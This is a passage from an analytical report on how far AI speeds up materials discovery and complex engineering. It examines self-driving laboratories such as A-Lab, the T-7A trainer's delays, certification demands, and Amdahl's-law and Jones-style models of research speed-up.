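Most of the 33 values also come from replaying old data or from computer simulations. Only seven come from new physical experiments, and even those can leave out part of the work. One laboratory making quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light, reported results that give a factor of 37.5, apparently because four rounds of AI-guided search beat the best of 150 evenly spread experiments. But the software had already learned from those 150 experiments, so the AI-guided search took 154 steps in total to beat what the other method reached in 150.

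### Fewer experiments can take longer

Suppose each alloy in the earlier example needs a day in a furnace that holds 30 samples. Random sampling needs 60 samples, which fill the furnace twice and take two days. The AI-guided search needs only ten samples, but it takes ten days if it waits for each result before choosing the next sample. It saves the material for 50 samples but takes eight days longer. Software can also choose samples in batches, but then it has to choose each batch before seeing any of that batch's results.

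The acceleration factor also leaves out the time spent building the robots, repairing them and deciding what to look for. Estimating a task speed-up in calendar time requires timing the whole search and comparing it with the same search done another way.

The strongest example that reports how long the work took is the search for a catalyst that helps turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Edward Sargent and colleagues made metal alloy powders with robots and used equipment that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Their model showed how each feature of an alloy affected its predictions, and the chemists could edit those relationships when they disagreed. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team found a catalyst with record performance in 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods.

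That would make the search 12 times faster, but the 60 weeks is an estimate, and nobody did the conventional search for comparison. Sargent also co-wrote the article. A large gain is plausible because testing took little time and the chemists' involvement helped the software avoid learning everything from scratch. But the 5 weeks end with a good catalyst in the laboratory, long before a chemical plant could use it.

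### A-Lab

The most disputed self-driving laboratory is A-Lab, which Yan Zeng, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues built at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The team chose target materials that were predicted to be stable or nearly stable and were missing from the main database of known crystals. They left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and anything that would react with air. For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes, based on similar known materials. Another model suggested a temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and X-rayed it, and software identified the compounds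 it contained.

If less than half of the product was the target, another program designed a new recipe. It assumed that solids react two at a time, and recorded which pairs had reacted and what they formed. One target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, formed poorly because the ingredients first made two stable phosphates, and turning those into the target would release only 8 meV per atom. The program found a route through a different intermediate, where the remaining reaction would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

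Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the paper soon after it came out, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University joined him to reanalyse the results. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they examined all 41 compounds, plus two more that the A-Lab team had made with manual help, and concluded that none was new.

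Much of the argument concerns Rietveld refinement, in which software calculates the X-ray pattern a proposed crystal would produce, then adjusts the crystal's details until the pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A close match can still be wrong, because another crystal or a mixture of known ones might match just as well. Leeman and colleagues argue that chemists must rule out known compounds before announcing a new one. They found that many of A-Lab's automatic matches were poor and that known compounds often explained the patterns better.

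They also found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known disordered compounds. Juelsholt later found the same problem in MatterGen's one synthesised crystal.

Ceder replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was on neither team, considered the approach worthy of a leading journal. She also thought that a knowledgeable person still had to check what the robot had made.

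In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret the paper's claims of novelty. By "new" they had meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They rechecked the X-ray data by hand, and the new analysis, which reviewers assessed, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

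By the A-Lab team's definition of success, the corrected total is 36 successful syntheses out of 57 targets, or 63%. The team counts a disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as an old compound if chemists had already reported it. The two sides also still disagree about what many of the samples contain. The A-Lab paper is no longer evidence that the lab discovered any new materials.

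The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, is more useful as a record of how synthesis fails. Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, so in 17 days A-Lab recorded nearly 250 failures, the kind of result that synthesis models lack. The team saw no clear link between a target's predicted stability and whether A-Lab could make it, although all the targets were on or very close to the hull.

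Of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make, 11 failed because their ingredients reacted too slowly. The team reground some of these samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets. One other target failed because an ingredient evaporated, and another because the sample turned to glass. Errors in the energy calculations probably explain three more failures, and the last target was predicted to be slightly unstable anyway.

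A-Lab's robots ran about 21 recipes a day, probably more than a chemist would manage. But nobody timed a human team on the same targets, so the task speed-up is unknown.

### A newer A-Lab

In late 2025 Ceder's group ran a second laboratory inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box, because many battery materials react with air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory made and tested 352 samples in 53 days. The group was looking for lithium chlorides that conduct lithium ions well, for batteries with a solid electrolyte instead of the usual liquid one. AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 designed 263 of the samples.

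The agents made sensible decisions. For example, when a mixture of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine conducted poorly and still showed traces of an unreacted ingredient, one agent raised the furnace temperature in steps from 450 to 550 °C. A slightly different version of the mixture then conducted about three times as well and was among the best in the campaign.

One of the first 75 agent-designed samples succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the 77 samples in the initial test succeeded, but the researchers had designed some of them to check the equipment.

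Heating was the bottleneck, at 21 hours per cycle. Weighing took about 19 minutes per sample, mixing 20 minutes, and grinding and preparation for the X-ray machine 37 minutes. The two furnaces held up to six samples each and could handle nearly 14 samples a day if they were always full, but the average was under seven. People still had to seal the X-ray samples and carry them to the machine. Better decisions by the agents could reduce the number of heating cycles, but shortening each cycle would require different chemistry or equipment.

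Huerta and colleagues expect the slowest step in chemical discovery to shift from generating data to combining different kinds of knowledge. In the same year, Schlesinger and colleagues called synthesis the main bottleneck. Schlesinger's description fits better for materials that spend most of a day in a furnace. The propylene team could test 30 catalysts in two hours, so the shift that Huerta and colleagues expect may already have begun in that work.

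### From a few grams to a product

To use the new lithium chloride, a battery company would first have to make kilograms and then tonnes of it instead of grams. Material heats less evenly in a large furnace than in a small crucible, so the recipe may need to change. The whole process also has to stay free of moist air.

The company also needs every batch to behave the same. Fei and colleagues found that another of their best conductors contained a second compound, typically 15 to 30% by weight, and the agents never managed to remove it without losing conductivity. It may be responsible for much of the performance. A factory would have to keep its share constant, or the batteries would vary.

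Cost can end the project at this point. The improved mixture contains scandium, which the original A-Lab team excluded from its targets as exceedingly rare. A search that scores mixtures only on conductivity does not penalize scandium for its cost.

AI can help scale up production of new materials. Adesiji and colleagues describe a project to improve the open-air manufacture of perovskite solar cells, a newer type of cell. After testing 85 sets of process conditions, the AI-guided search had found four times as many high-performing films as a search that spread its tests evenly. Someone still has to build the production line and run full batches on it, where a mistake wastes much more material.

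Ageing tests take longer. If a battery has to last ten years, its maker can't wait ten years before selling it, so engineers speed up the damage with heat. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions run twice as fast for every 10 °C:

ageing speed-up = 2^((test temperature − normal temperature) ÷ 10).

A test at 60 °C on a product normally used at 20 °C would run 16 times faster, so ten years would take about seven and a half months. But the heat may start a reaction that would never happen at 20 °C, or the test may miss cracks caused by repeated charging. Engineers can compare fast tests of an established material with years of real use, but a new material has no such record, so they need slower tests as well.

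In one benchmark that Adesiji and colleagues list, an AI-guided search for long-lived batteries needed a fifth as many experiments as random sampling. Running fewer experiments frees up test equipment, but each battery still has to age before its lifetime can be measured. A model can also estimate lifetime from the first few weeks of data, which could save time. Relying on these estimates is riskiest for a new chemistry, because the model was trained on how other materials fail.

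Qualification requires many samples even when the first ones do well. For critical aircraft parts, designers use a strength value that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. Without assuming how strengths are distributed, engineers need 299 samples to find such a value. The chance that all 299 come from the strongest 99% of the material is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, so engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the material is stronger than the weakest sample. The samples should come from several production batches, which takes time to arrange.

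The software in a self-driving laboratory reduces the number of experiments by skipping unpromising recipes. Skipping recipes doesn't help in qualification, where engineers test a single recipe to learn how bad its worst samples are. Simulation can replace some tests, but only if the customer or regulator accepts it.

Even a qualified material needs a buyer. To use a new battery material, a car maker may have to redesign its battery pack and repeat its own safety tests, and it will want to know that the supplier can deliver for years. It may reasonably decide that a 10% improvement isn't worth the effort.

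| Step | What AI does | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a recipe | Suggests ingredients and temperatures | Trying recipes, most of which fail |
| Making samples | Chooses the next sample and directs robots | Heating and repairs |
| Scale-up | Searches for good process settings | Building equipment and running full batches |
| Ageing tests | Chooses tests and estimates lifetimes early | Waiting for samples to age |
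| Qualification | Helps analyse results and simulate some tests | Making and testing many batches, and getting approval |
| Customer adoption | Little directly | Redesign, customers' own tests and contracts |

The usual estimate is that a new material takes 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. The US government gave this range in 2011, when it launched the Materials Genome Initiative to halve the time. Lithium cobalt oxide fits the range, since John Goodenough's group reported it as a battery material in 1980 and Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. The range describes new classes of material that succeeded. A small change to an existing alloy can take less time, and most candidates never reach a customer.

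### AI-found materials on the market

None of the studies described here reports that one of its materials is on sale or in pilot production. Their most advanced results are working samples or good results in laboratory tests.

Lila Sciences, a well-funded American company that builds automated laboratories, has made the broadest claims. Huerta and colleagues, two of whom work there, write that Lila's system has already found better catalysts for hydrogen production, as well as messenger RNA medicines that outperform commercial candidates. They give no measurements and don't name the catalysts, so outsiders can't check how much better the catalysts are or how long the work took.

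Google DeepMind's best-known result in this field is the GNoME list of predictions, and its stability data helped the A-Lab team choose targets. In December 2025, DeepMind announced plans for its own automated materials laboratory in Britain. Periodic Labs, co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and A-Lab, also plans to combine AI with robotic experiments. It raised $300 million in 2025, which reflects investors' expectations but is not evidence that its laboratory has produced results.

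A company may keep a promising material secret while customers test it, so some materials found with AI could be in pilot plants without any announcement. It is also early, since GNoME and the first A-Lab paper are only three years old. On the usual timetable, a material found in 2023 would reach its first customers between 2033 and 2043. If AI halved that time, the first products would arrive between 2028 and 2033.

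## Combining parts into working systems

A new battery material or chip is useful only inside a product, alongside parts that other teams designed. Engineers combine these parts late in most projects, during a stage called systems integration. Fixing the faults they find at this stage can take up the time that faster design saved.

### Faults that no single part has

A product with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs of parts that might affect each other. A small drone with six parts (a battery, motors, a flight computer, a radio, a camera and a frame) has 15 pairs. A drone with twelve parts has 66, so doubling the parts more than quadruples the pairs.

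Suppose a drone's battery supplies 12 volts at rest and loses 0.05 volts for every ampere it delivers. The computer draws one ampere and needs at least 10 volts. The motors draw 60 amperes at full power and need more than 8 volts. The battery can run the computer alone, at 11.95 volts, or the motors alone, at 9 volts. But when the drone takes off at full power with both connected, the voltage drops to about 9 and the computer restarts in the air.

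A system can have a fault even when each part meets its specification. If it takes three parts together to cause the fault, testing them two at a time won't reveal it. Six parts form 57 groups of two or more, and twelve parts form 4,083. Engineers can't test every group under every condition, so they have to guess which ones matter.

The repair can also conflict with another requirement. A bigger battery would hold its voltage better, but it would make the drone heavier and might shorten its range. A voltage regulator for the computer would weigh less, but it would add a seventh part and raise the number of pairs of parts from 15 to 21.

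Most parts of a large product barely affect each other, and engineers try to limit these effects further by grouping parts into modules with agreed connections. Twelve parts form 66 pairs that could affect each other. Dividing them into three modules of four leaves 18 pairs of parts within modules and three pairs of modules. This works only if the modules affect each other solely through the agreed connections, but they often also do so through heat, vibration and weight.

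The StormBreaker, a recent American bomb, shows that the system around a finished part can delay its use for years. The bomb became ready for use on the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter in January 2026. On the F-35, it is two years late and may slip another two because of problems with that aircraft's software, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

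### DARPA's fivefold goal

In 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, began Adaptive Vehicle Make, a programme aimed at this problem. It was meant to cut the development time of complex military systems "by a factor of five or more", as DARPA put it. One part, META, covered systems engineering, integration and testing, according to DARPA's *Adaptive Vehicle Make*. Another, iFAB, covered manufacturing, and a third, FANG, was to try out the tools on a ground vehicle.

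META had three main ideas. Engineers would compare overall designs before writing detailed requirements for every part. They would assemble a design from a library of trusted computer models of components instead of starting from scratch. They would then check the assembled design by computer to find faults before anyone built it.

De Weck's 2012 paper *Feasibility of a 5x Speedup in System Development due to META Design* estimated the gain from META by simulating the work of a development team. In the simulation, a project with 3,000 requirements took 70 months with the traditional process and about 16 with META, a speed-up of 4.4 times. When de Weck checked the model against data from the design of the Boeing 777's electric power system, the speed-up was 3.8 times.

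No team had finished a project 4.4 times faster. That figure came from a simulation that assumed META would catch 70% of problems early and that half of the design would be new. The result is useful for setting targets because it estimates how much time a team could save if the tools worked that well, but it isn't evidence that they do.

The vehicle trial could have supplied that evidence. DARPA planned three design competitions and announced the winner of the first in April 2013. The programme's manufacturing team then built the winning design, and DARPA concluded that the test data verified the approach. In February 2014, DARPA (2014) announced that it would hand the tools to industry years earlier than planned, through a new manufacturing institute. It also dropped the other two open competitions, partly because military design involves sensitive information and specialist qualifications.

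DARPA presented the early handover as a success, and the tools had produced a design that people could build. But the agency acknowledged that even its most developed software was less mature than a commercial product. It showed a power pack, the unit that drives a vehicle, being tested, but gave no development time to compare with a conventional project's. The fivefold goal therefore remained untested on a complete vehicle.

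### The T-7A's fast start

The T-7A Red Hawk has gone much further. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed this two-seat jet to replace the US Air Force's T-38 trainer, which is more than 60 years old. The Air Force's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C* describes it as the service's first aircraft designed and built with all-digital methods.

The early results were impressive. The jet went from computer design to first flight in 36 months, according to Boeing's *Computer screen to first flight in three years* (2020). Production and maintenance engineers could see the design as it developed and ask for changes before anyone ordered parts. Boeing built the front of the fuselage in St Louis and Saab designed the rear in Sweden. *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025), a review by a National Academies expert committee, reports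 that workers first joined the two sections in 30 minutes, a job that typically takes days. The largest deviation from the intended outer shape was 0.007 inches, compared with 0.25 inches on earlier prototypes.

Boeing's suppliers also pre-drilled most holes precisely enough that workers did not have to drill them during assembly. GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) reports that, according to company officials, this cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80%. *The "eT-7A" Red Hawk*, an article in the Dutch aviation magazine *Scramble*, repeats a claim that digital methods had halved software development time.

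The rest of the project has been slower. The first prototype flew in December 2016, and the Air Force expects to have its first 14 aircraft ready for pilot training in autumn 2027, nearly 11 years later. The dates have moved several times:

| Schedule | Production decision | First aircraft ready for use |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate, 2010 | September 2016 | July 2017 |
| Development contract, 2018 | December 2023 | March 2026 |
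| Revised plan, January 2023 | February 2025 | January 2027 |
| Position in mid-2026 | Made in spring 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

The first three schedules come from GAO, and the expected date in the last row comes from Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026). The 2010 dates are approximate.

GAO wrote in 2023 that the trainer was nearly ten years late. Most of that delay came before Boeing had a contract. The 2010 estimate had development starting in November 2012, but the Air Force had other funding priorities and didn't award the contract until September 2018. The late start accounts for 70 of the 114 months between the original target date and the 2023 one. The 2018 schedule added another 34 months by allowing more time for development than the 2010 estimate had. The remaining ten months were slippage after the contract award, and the date has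 since slipped by most of another year.

The later slippage is also larger than it looks, because the Air Force has lowered the standard for the first aircraft. In 2025 it decided to start with a jet roughly as good as the T-38 instead of waiting for abilities the T-38 lacks. Developmental testing will continue until May 2029.

### What delayed the T-7A after 2018

The escape system is the clearest integration problem. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy, the seat rockets out through the hole, and software controls when the parachute opens. Designers had coiled the cord above the pilot's head to keep large pieces of canopy from hitting the pilot, but this concentrated the blast at the most sensitive place in the cockpit. In early tests, the pressure was high enough to cause a concussion in more than 20% of ejections, while the Air Force allows 5%.

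Testers also found that fragments could stick to the pilot and that the parachute could open while the seat was badly aligned. The cord, canopy, seat, parachute and pilot's body all affect the result. In February 2023 the Air Force tried a cord with less explosive, which greatly reduced the pressure, but the fragment and parachute problems remained.

Some of the delay came instead from a disagreement between the Air Force and Boeing about how to apply the injury standards. It was part of the reason more than 15 months passed between that test and the previous one. The Air Force had tightened those standards in 2016 to cover moderate injuries such as concussion. This was two years before the contract, but Boeing and Saab had already built a prototype.

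A second integration problem appeared in flight. When the jet flew slowly with its nose at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the airflow made the wings move unexpectedly. A programme engineer told GAO that neither wind tunnels nor computer models predict this behaviour well. The National Academies committee thought that better use of digital tools might have revealed both this problem and those with the escape system earlier, but agreed that models are less reliable near the limits of what an aircraft can do.

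Engineers expected to correct the movement with new flight software. Boeing planned to finish it in mid-2023, while Air Force experts expected it to need five or six more versions, at about six months each. The Air Force's estimate was closer. In 2026, GAO reported that Boeing still expected to need four more incremental releases and then another. Even if digital methods halved the time for some of the software, they didn't keep the finished version on schedule.

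Other delays had little to do with how the parts worked together. Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing completed only 42% of 794 planned test flights because of weather, maintenance and operational problems. It kept one prototype flying with parts from the other. In 2026 the Air Force again had too few aircraft available because of a lack of spare parts and problems with maintenance staff.

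The contract also caused problems. Boeing agreed to a fixed price and has lost $3.2 billion on the programme. The Air Force did not require Boeing to hand over its digital models, so Air Force engineers can view the 3D models but can't use them to simulate the jet's performance or write maintenance instructions. In January 2023 the full parts list was more than three years overdue, and Boeing had supplied about a third of it.

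| Problem | Main cause | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Development began in 2018 instead of 2012 | Air Force funding and priorities | Planning |
| Unsafe ejection | Interaction of cord, canopy, seat and parachute | Integration |
| 15 months between ejection tests | Partly a dispute over injury standards | Requirements |
| Unexpected wing movement and extra software versions | Behaviour of the whole aircraft in flight | Integration |
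| Missed test flights | Weather, parts and maintenance | Suppliers and operations |
| Missing models and parts data | Terms of the contract and Boeing's agreements with suppliers | Contract |

GAO does not say how much each of these causes contributed to the delay after 2018, and the causes make each other worse. A government official told Breaking Defense that Boeing knew too little about its suppliers' parts, so the company took a long time to work out what to do when a new fault appeared.

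According to Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023), the Air Force said the jet's delays showed the limits of digital design. The National Academies committee concluded that the problems did not cancel the benefits of digital engineering. The two views are compatible. The digital tools sped up design and assembly, and the jet's outer shape has barely changed since the prototypes. The tools helped less with ejection and steep flight, where the models were weak, and little with spare parts.

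### Weapon programmes in general

The T-7A's development has not been especially slow by the standards of American weapons. Its first use is expected about nine years after the 2018 contract. In July 2026, GAO found that the 43 largest weapon programmes that had already delivered a usable system took 11 years on average. Another 17 had yet to deliver one and expected to take more than 12 years, and six others had no new date. But a trainer is simpler than a submarine or a stealth fighter, so nine years doesn't show that digital design sped up the T-7A's development.

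The averages also can't be used to judge digital engineering, because few of the programmes use it fully. GAO looks for a digital twin, a virtual copy that receives current data from the real system, and a digital thread, which gives everyone working on the system the same up-to-date information. The T-7A has a digital model but no digital twin or digital thread.

GAO puts more weight on starting with technology that already works. Of 40 programmes that entered a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025, each with a five-year limit, 18 began with immature technologies. The F-15EX, a new version of a long-established fighter, began with mature ones and reached full-rate production within five years. By contrast, the Navy's work to fit a new hypersonic missile to its Zumwalt destroyers was about nine months behind schedule because of unforeseen testing and production problems, according to Breaking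 Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

A new Army aircraft that will replace some Black Hawk helicopters should be a better test of digital methods. The Army has designated it a pioneer in digital engineering and received two virtual prototypes in July 2025, but the first flight isn't due until early 2028. The aircraft is already heavier than planned, a typical integration problem because every team's part adds to the total weight. Army leaders have moved the start of production forward by 18 months, even though an earlier review found it could be up to 18 months late. Officials told GAO that the earlier prototype date has left less opportunity to reduce the aircraft's weight beforehand.

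### Car makers that halved their schedules

Car development is better evidence that a whole project can go faster. Several car makers, notably in China, have cut the time they take to develop a new model from about four years to about two, even though a car has thousands of parts, has to pass safety tests and has to go into mass production.

Simulation has probably helped. Engineers can crash a virtual car many times before they build a real one, and a surrogate model can quickly estimate how a change in shape affects drag. But car makers in Europe, Japan and the United States can buy much the same software, so access is unlikely to explain why some companies are twice as fast as others.

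Reused platforms could explain more. A platform is the set of major parts, such as the chassis, battery and motors, that several models share. Suppose a car has twelve major systems and a new model keeps eight of them unchanged. The company has already checked the 28 pairs among those eight, so 38 of the 66 pairs are new. If the four new systems connect to the old ones the same way as before, only the six pairs among the new systems need a full investigation. The amount of work avoided depends on how well the old connections fit the new car.

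How a company is organised also affects how quickly it can develop a product. A company that makes its own batteries and electronics, as BYD does, can resolve a conflict between two parts without renegotiating a supplier's contract. It can also prepare the factory while engineers are still testing the design. This saves months if the tests go well, but if they reveal a serious fault, the company may have to replace expensive tools.

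Some of the gain may come from accepting more risk after launch. A carmaker can sell a car before every software feature is ready and send updates later. This is reasonable for a navigation menu but much less so for brakes. The Air Force is doing something similar with the T-7A, whose first users will have to avoid rain until Boeing fixes panels that let in water.

There is little public evidence on how much each of these causes contributes. Even the factor of two depends on the baseline, because a four-year project that included a new platform involved more work than a two-year project that reused one. A fair comparison would follow similar models from the same company, before and after it adopted AI tools, and count faults after sale as well as months to launch. Without such a comparison, the car industry shows that complex products can reach customers much sooner, but not that AI is the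 main reason.

### AI agents beyond single parts

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have improved quickly at practical work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as the professional did. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

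This is a large gain in just over a year. Some of the projects, such as architecture and product design, require an agent to satisfy several requirements at once, but very little of the work is systems integration, which would mean building the product, connecting it to another company's part and finding out why the two don't work together. A freelancer can typically finish a project alone and deliver it as computer files.

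There is much less direct evidence on systems engineering. Many engineering benchmarks consist of exam-style questions or a single design problem that a simulator can score. These can test whether a model can answer questions about the principles of integration or balance several goals in one design, but not whether it would have detected that the T-7A's cord was in the wrong place.

A more useful test would give an agent the plans of a real product from before anyone had found its faults, then count how many of those faults the agent predicted and how many false alarms it raised. This would need detailed designs and honest records of failure. Companies have good reasons to keep both private, as chip makers do, and on the T-7A even the customer has struggled to get the data. The lack of such data also makes it hard to train AI for this work.

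AI may help sooner with the software that connects the parts, since programming is one of the things agents do best. On the T-7A, an agent might shorten the six months that the Air Force expected each version of the flight software to take. The time saved would depend on how much of the six months is spent writing code. Pilots would still have to fly each version to find its faults, and the programme has had trouble keeping enough aircraft flying.

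### What safety certification demands

Before Air Force pilots may fly a new aircraft, even to test it, the programme must show that the aircraft meets airworthiness standards, and officials at an appropriate level must accept every known risk. Civil regulators likewise require evidence that a design is safe before an airliner may carry passengers. In the essay *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, turbulence researcher Duraisamy writes that even if AI designed a better wing, a manufacturer would still need prototypes and thousands of hours of physical tests.

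The T-7A's ejection tests show why simulation can't simply replace them. In each test, engineers fix a cockpit to a rocket-like sled, propel it along a track and eject two instrumented manikins. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of injury is at most 5%, by counting injuries alone, they would need 59 ejections in a row without one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 5%. That would take 30 sled tests. In 2023, the Air Force thought it still needed to run at least seven.

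It can manage with fewer because the instruments record pressure and acceleration, which engineers use to estimate the risk of injury. So even the physical test relies partly on a model of how much force a human body can withstand. Officials told GAO that there were few data and few methods for estimating brain injury from a blast in an enclosed cockpit. A faster simulation of the explosion would not have provided the missing data or methods.

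Regulators accept simulation most readily when earlier tests have shown that it works for the same kind of problem. Section 25.307 of the US rules for large airliners, for example, lets a manufacturer use analysis to show that a structure is strong enough, but only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that type of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer must do load tests. This favours small changes to familiar designs, and reused platforms also save car makers the most work on such changes.

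When engineers loaded the T-7A's airframe on the ground, the results matched their calculations, which is a good reason to trust similar calculations for a small change. Air Force specialists also verified some requirements remotely by viewing Boeing's 3D models. But the predictions for flight at steep angles were wrong, so flight tests were necessary.

Engineers who use an AI surrogate must show that it matches the slower simulation, in addition to showing that the simulation matches reality. This is hardest for unusual designs, where surrogates tend to make their largest errors and few earlier tests are available for comparison. A surrogate can still help a team choose which few conditions to test physically, but there is little public evidence of how much certification time this has saved.

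Certification also requires records of how each part was made. Boeing's agreements with its suppliers did not secure all the data on parts whose failure could kill someone, according to an Air Force presentation obtained by Breaking Defense. As a result, the first 82 T-7As will probably fly with a risk rated "serious", the second-highest level. An Air Force general noted that the rating reflects missing data and that some of the parts, such as the engine, have a long record in other aircraft. But without the data, engineers can't work out which limits on flying the jet would avoid the risk. They will have to go back to individual manufacturers to check how they made the parts.

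## How slow steps limit the overall speed-up

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. The rest takes as long as before, which limits how much faster the whole program can run. The same reasoning applies to any job whose steps follow one another, and engineers call it Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + ... + *fₙ*/*sₙ*).

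Here *f* is a step's share of the original time and *s* is that step's task speed-up. For a research project, the result is the project speed-up.

### A 15-year materials project

Suppose a new alloy takes 15 years to go from idea to first use, the middle of the usual range. The search for a candidate material takes two years, synthesis and laboratory testing take three, and scale-up and qualification take ten.

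| Change | Search | Synthesis and testing | Scale-up and qualification | Total | Project speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years | 15 years | 1 |
| Search 100 times faster | 0.02 | 3 | 10 | 13.02 | 1.15 |
| Testing 6 times faster as well | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.52 | 1.43 |
| Search and testing take no time | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Last stage 1.43 times faster as well | 0.02 | 0.5 | 6.98 | 7.5 | 2 |
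| Last stage 10.2 times faster as well | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 10 |

A hundredfold speed-up cuts the search from two years to about a week, but the project still takes 13 years. Speeding up the search further could save at most another week. The sixfold speed-up assumed for testing is generous, because it is the median acceleration factor for self-driving laboratories, which measures savings in experiments rather than in time.

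To double the overall speed, the company would have to cut the last stage from ten years to seven. That task speed-up of 1.43 is small compared with 100 and 6, but it would have to come from building equipment, ageing samples, testing production batches and getting approval. If the company made only this change, the project would run 1.25 times as fast, a bigger gain than the hundredfold faster search brings. For a tenfold overall speed-up, the whole last stage would have to take less than a year.

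### Failed candidates and overlapping stages

The calculation assumes that every stage involves a fixed amount of work. But suppose the team spent three of the last stage's ten years on an alloy that cracked in an ageing test, then switched to its second choice. Using a model to rule out the first alloy at the start would save those three years. Together with the faster search and testing, this would cut the project to 7.52 years, about half the original time, without making any test in the last stage faster.

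Avoiding late failures is probably the best way for AI to shorten the last stage, but it is hard. Current models do not reliably predict whether chemists can make a compound, and they have little data on how new materials fail after years of use. If a model wrongly rejected good alloys, the company would miss out on them without knowing, because nobody would test them.

The stages can also overlap. The company could save a year or more by ordering production equipment while the laboratory was still testing the alloy, though it would take the same risk as car makers that prepare a factory early.

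### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law also leaves out money. A company that spends less on its search can spend more on testing. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes this into account by asking how much progress a fixed research budget can buy. He treats research as a large set of tasks and combines them in one equation:

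*Ż* = *ζZ*^*φ* × [∫ *r*(*j*)^*θ* d*j*]^(1/*θ*), with *θ* < 0.

*Z* is the outcome researchers want to improve, such as the highest temperature a turbine blade survives, and *Ż* is how fast it improves. Task *j* has output *r*(*j*), and the integral sums over all tasks. The constant *ζ* sets the scale, while *φ* determines whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises.

The parameter *θ* (theta) describes how far more of one task can make up for less of another. Apart from the factors in front, the equation is a kind of average, and *θ* determines which kind. Take two equally important tasks that both have an output of 1, and raise one of them to 1,000:

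| *θ* | Type of average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 500.5 |
| 0 | Geometric | 31.6 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 2.0 |
| Minus infinity | The smallest value | 1 |

When *θ* is 1, a huge improvement in one task makes up for the lack of improvement in the other, but when *θ* is −1, it can at most double the total. Jones notes that Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts in this second way, as a harmonic average.

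In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. Machines include AI, microscopes, furnaces and other equipment. The research team gives each task to whichever is cheaper for the same output, then divides its budget to get the most progress. The effect of AI depends on *θ*, on the share of tasks that machines perform and on how productive they are at those tasks.

### What better machines can achieve

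Suppose machines become *λ* times as productive at the tasks they already do. If *s* is their share of research spending and *θ* is −1, Jones's result simplifies to

gain in the rate of progress = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/√*λ*)².

In official figures for the United States and other rich countries, wages make up about two-thirds of R&D spending, so Jones usually sets *s* at one-third. With that value, machines that are 100 times as productive multiply the rate of progress by 2.04, and infinitely productive machines multiply it by 2.25.

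The 2.25 is the product of two equal gains. With *θ* at −1, one can think of the tasks as steps that follow one another, with the machine tasks taking up a third of the time as well as a third of the money. If the machine tasks take no time, the whole job takes two-thirds as long, so it finishes 1.5 times as fast. This is the only gain that Amdahl's law covers. The second gain arises because the machine tasks also no longer need money, so the team can spend 1.5 times as much on the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5.

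Even a 2.25-fold increase in the rate of progress is too high an estimate for AI, because much of the money not spent on wages goes to buildings, materials and laboratory equipment. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other half don't improve, infinitely capable AI raises the rate of progress by a factor of 1.44.

### When AI takes over human tasks

The gains are much larger if AI also replaces people. Let *h* be the share of today's human tasks that people still do. If machines are infinitely productive at everything else, then

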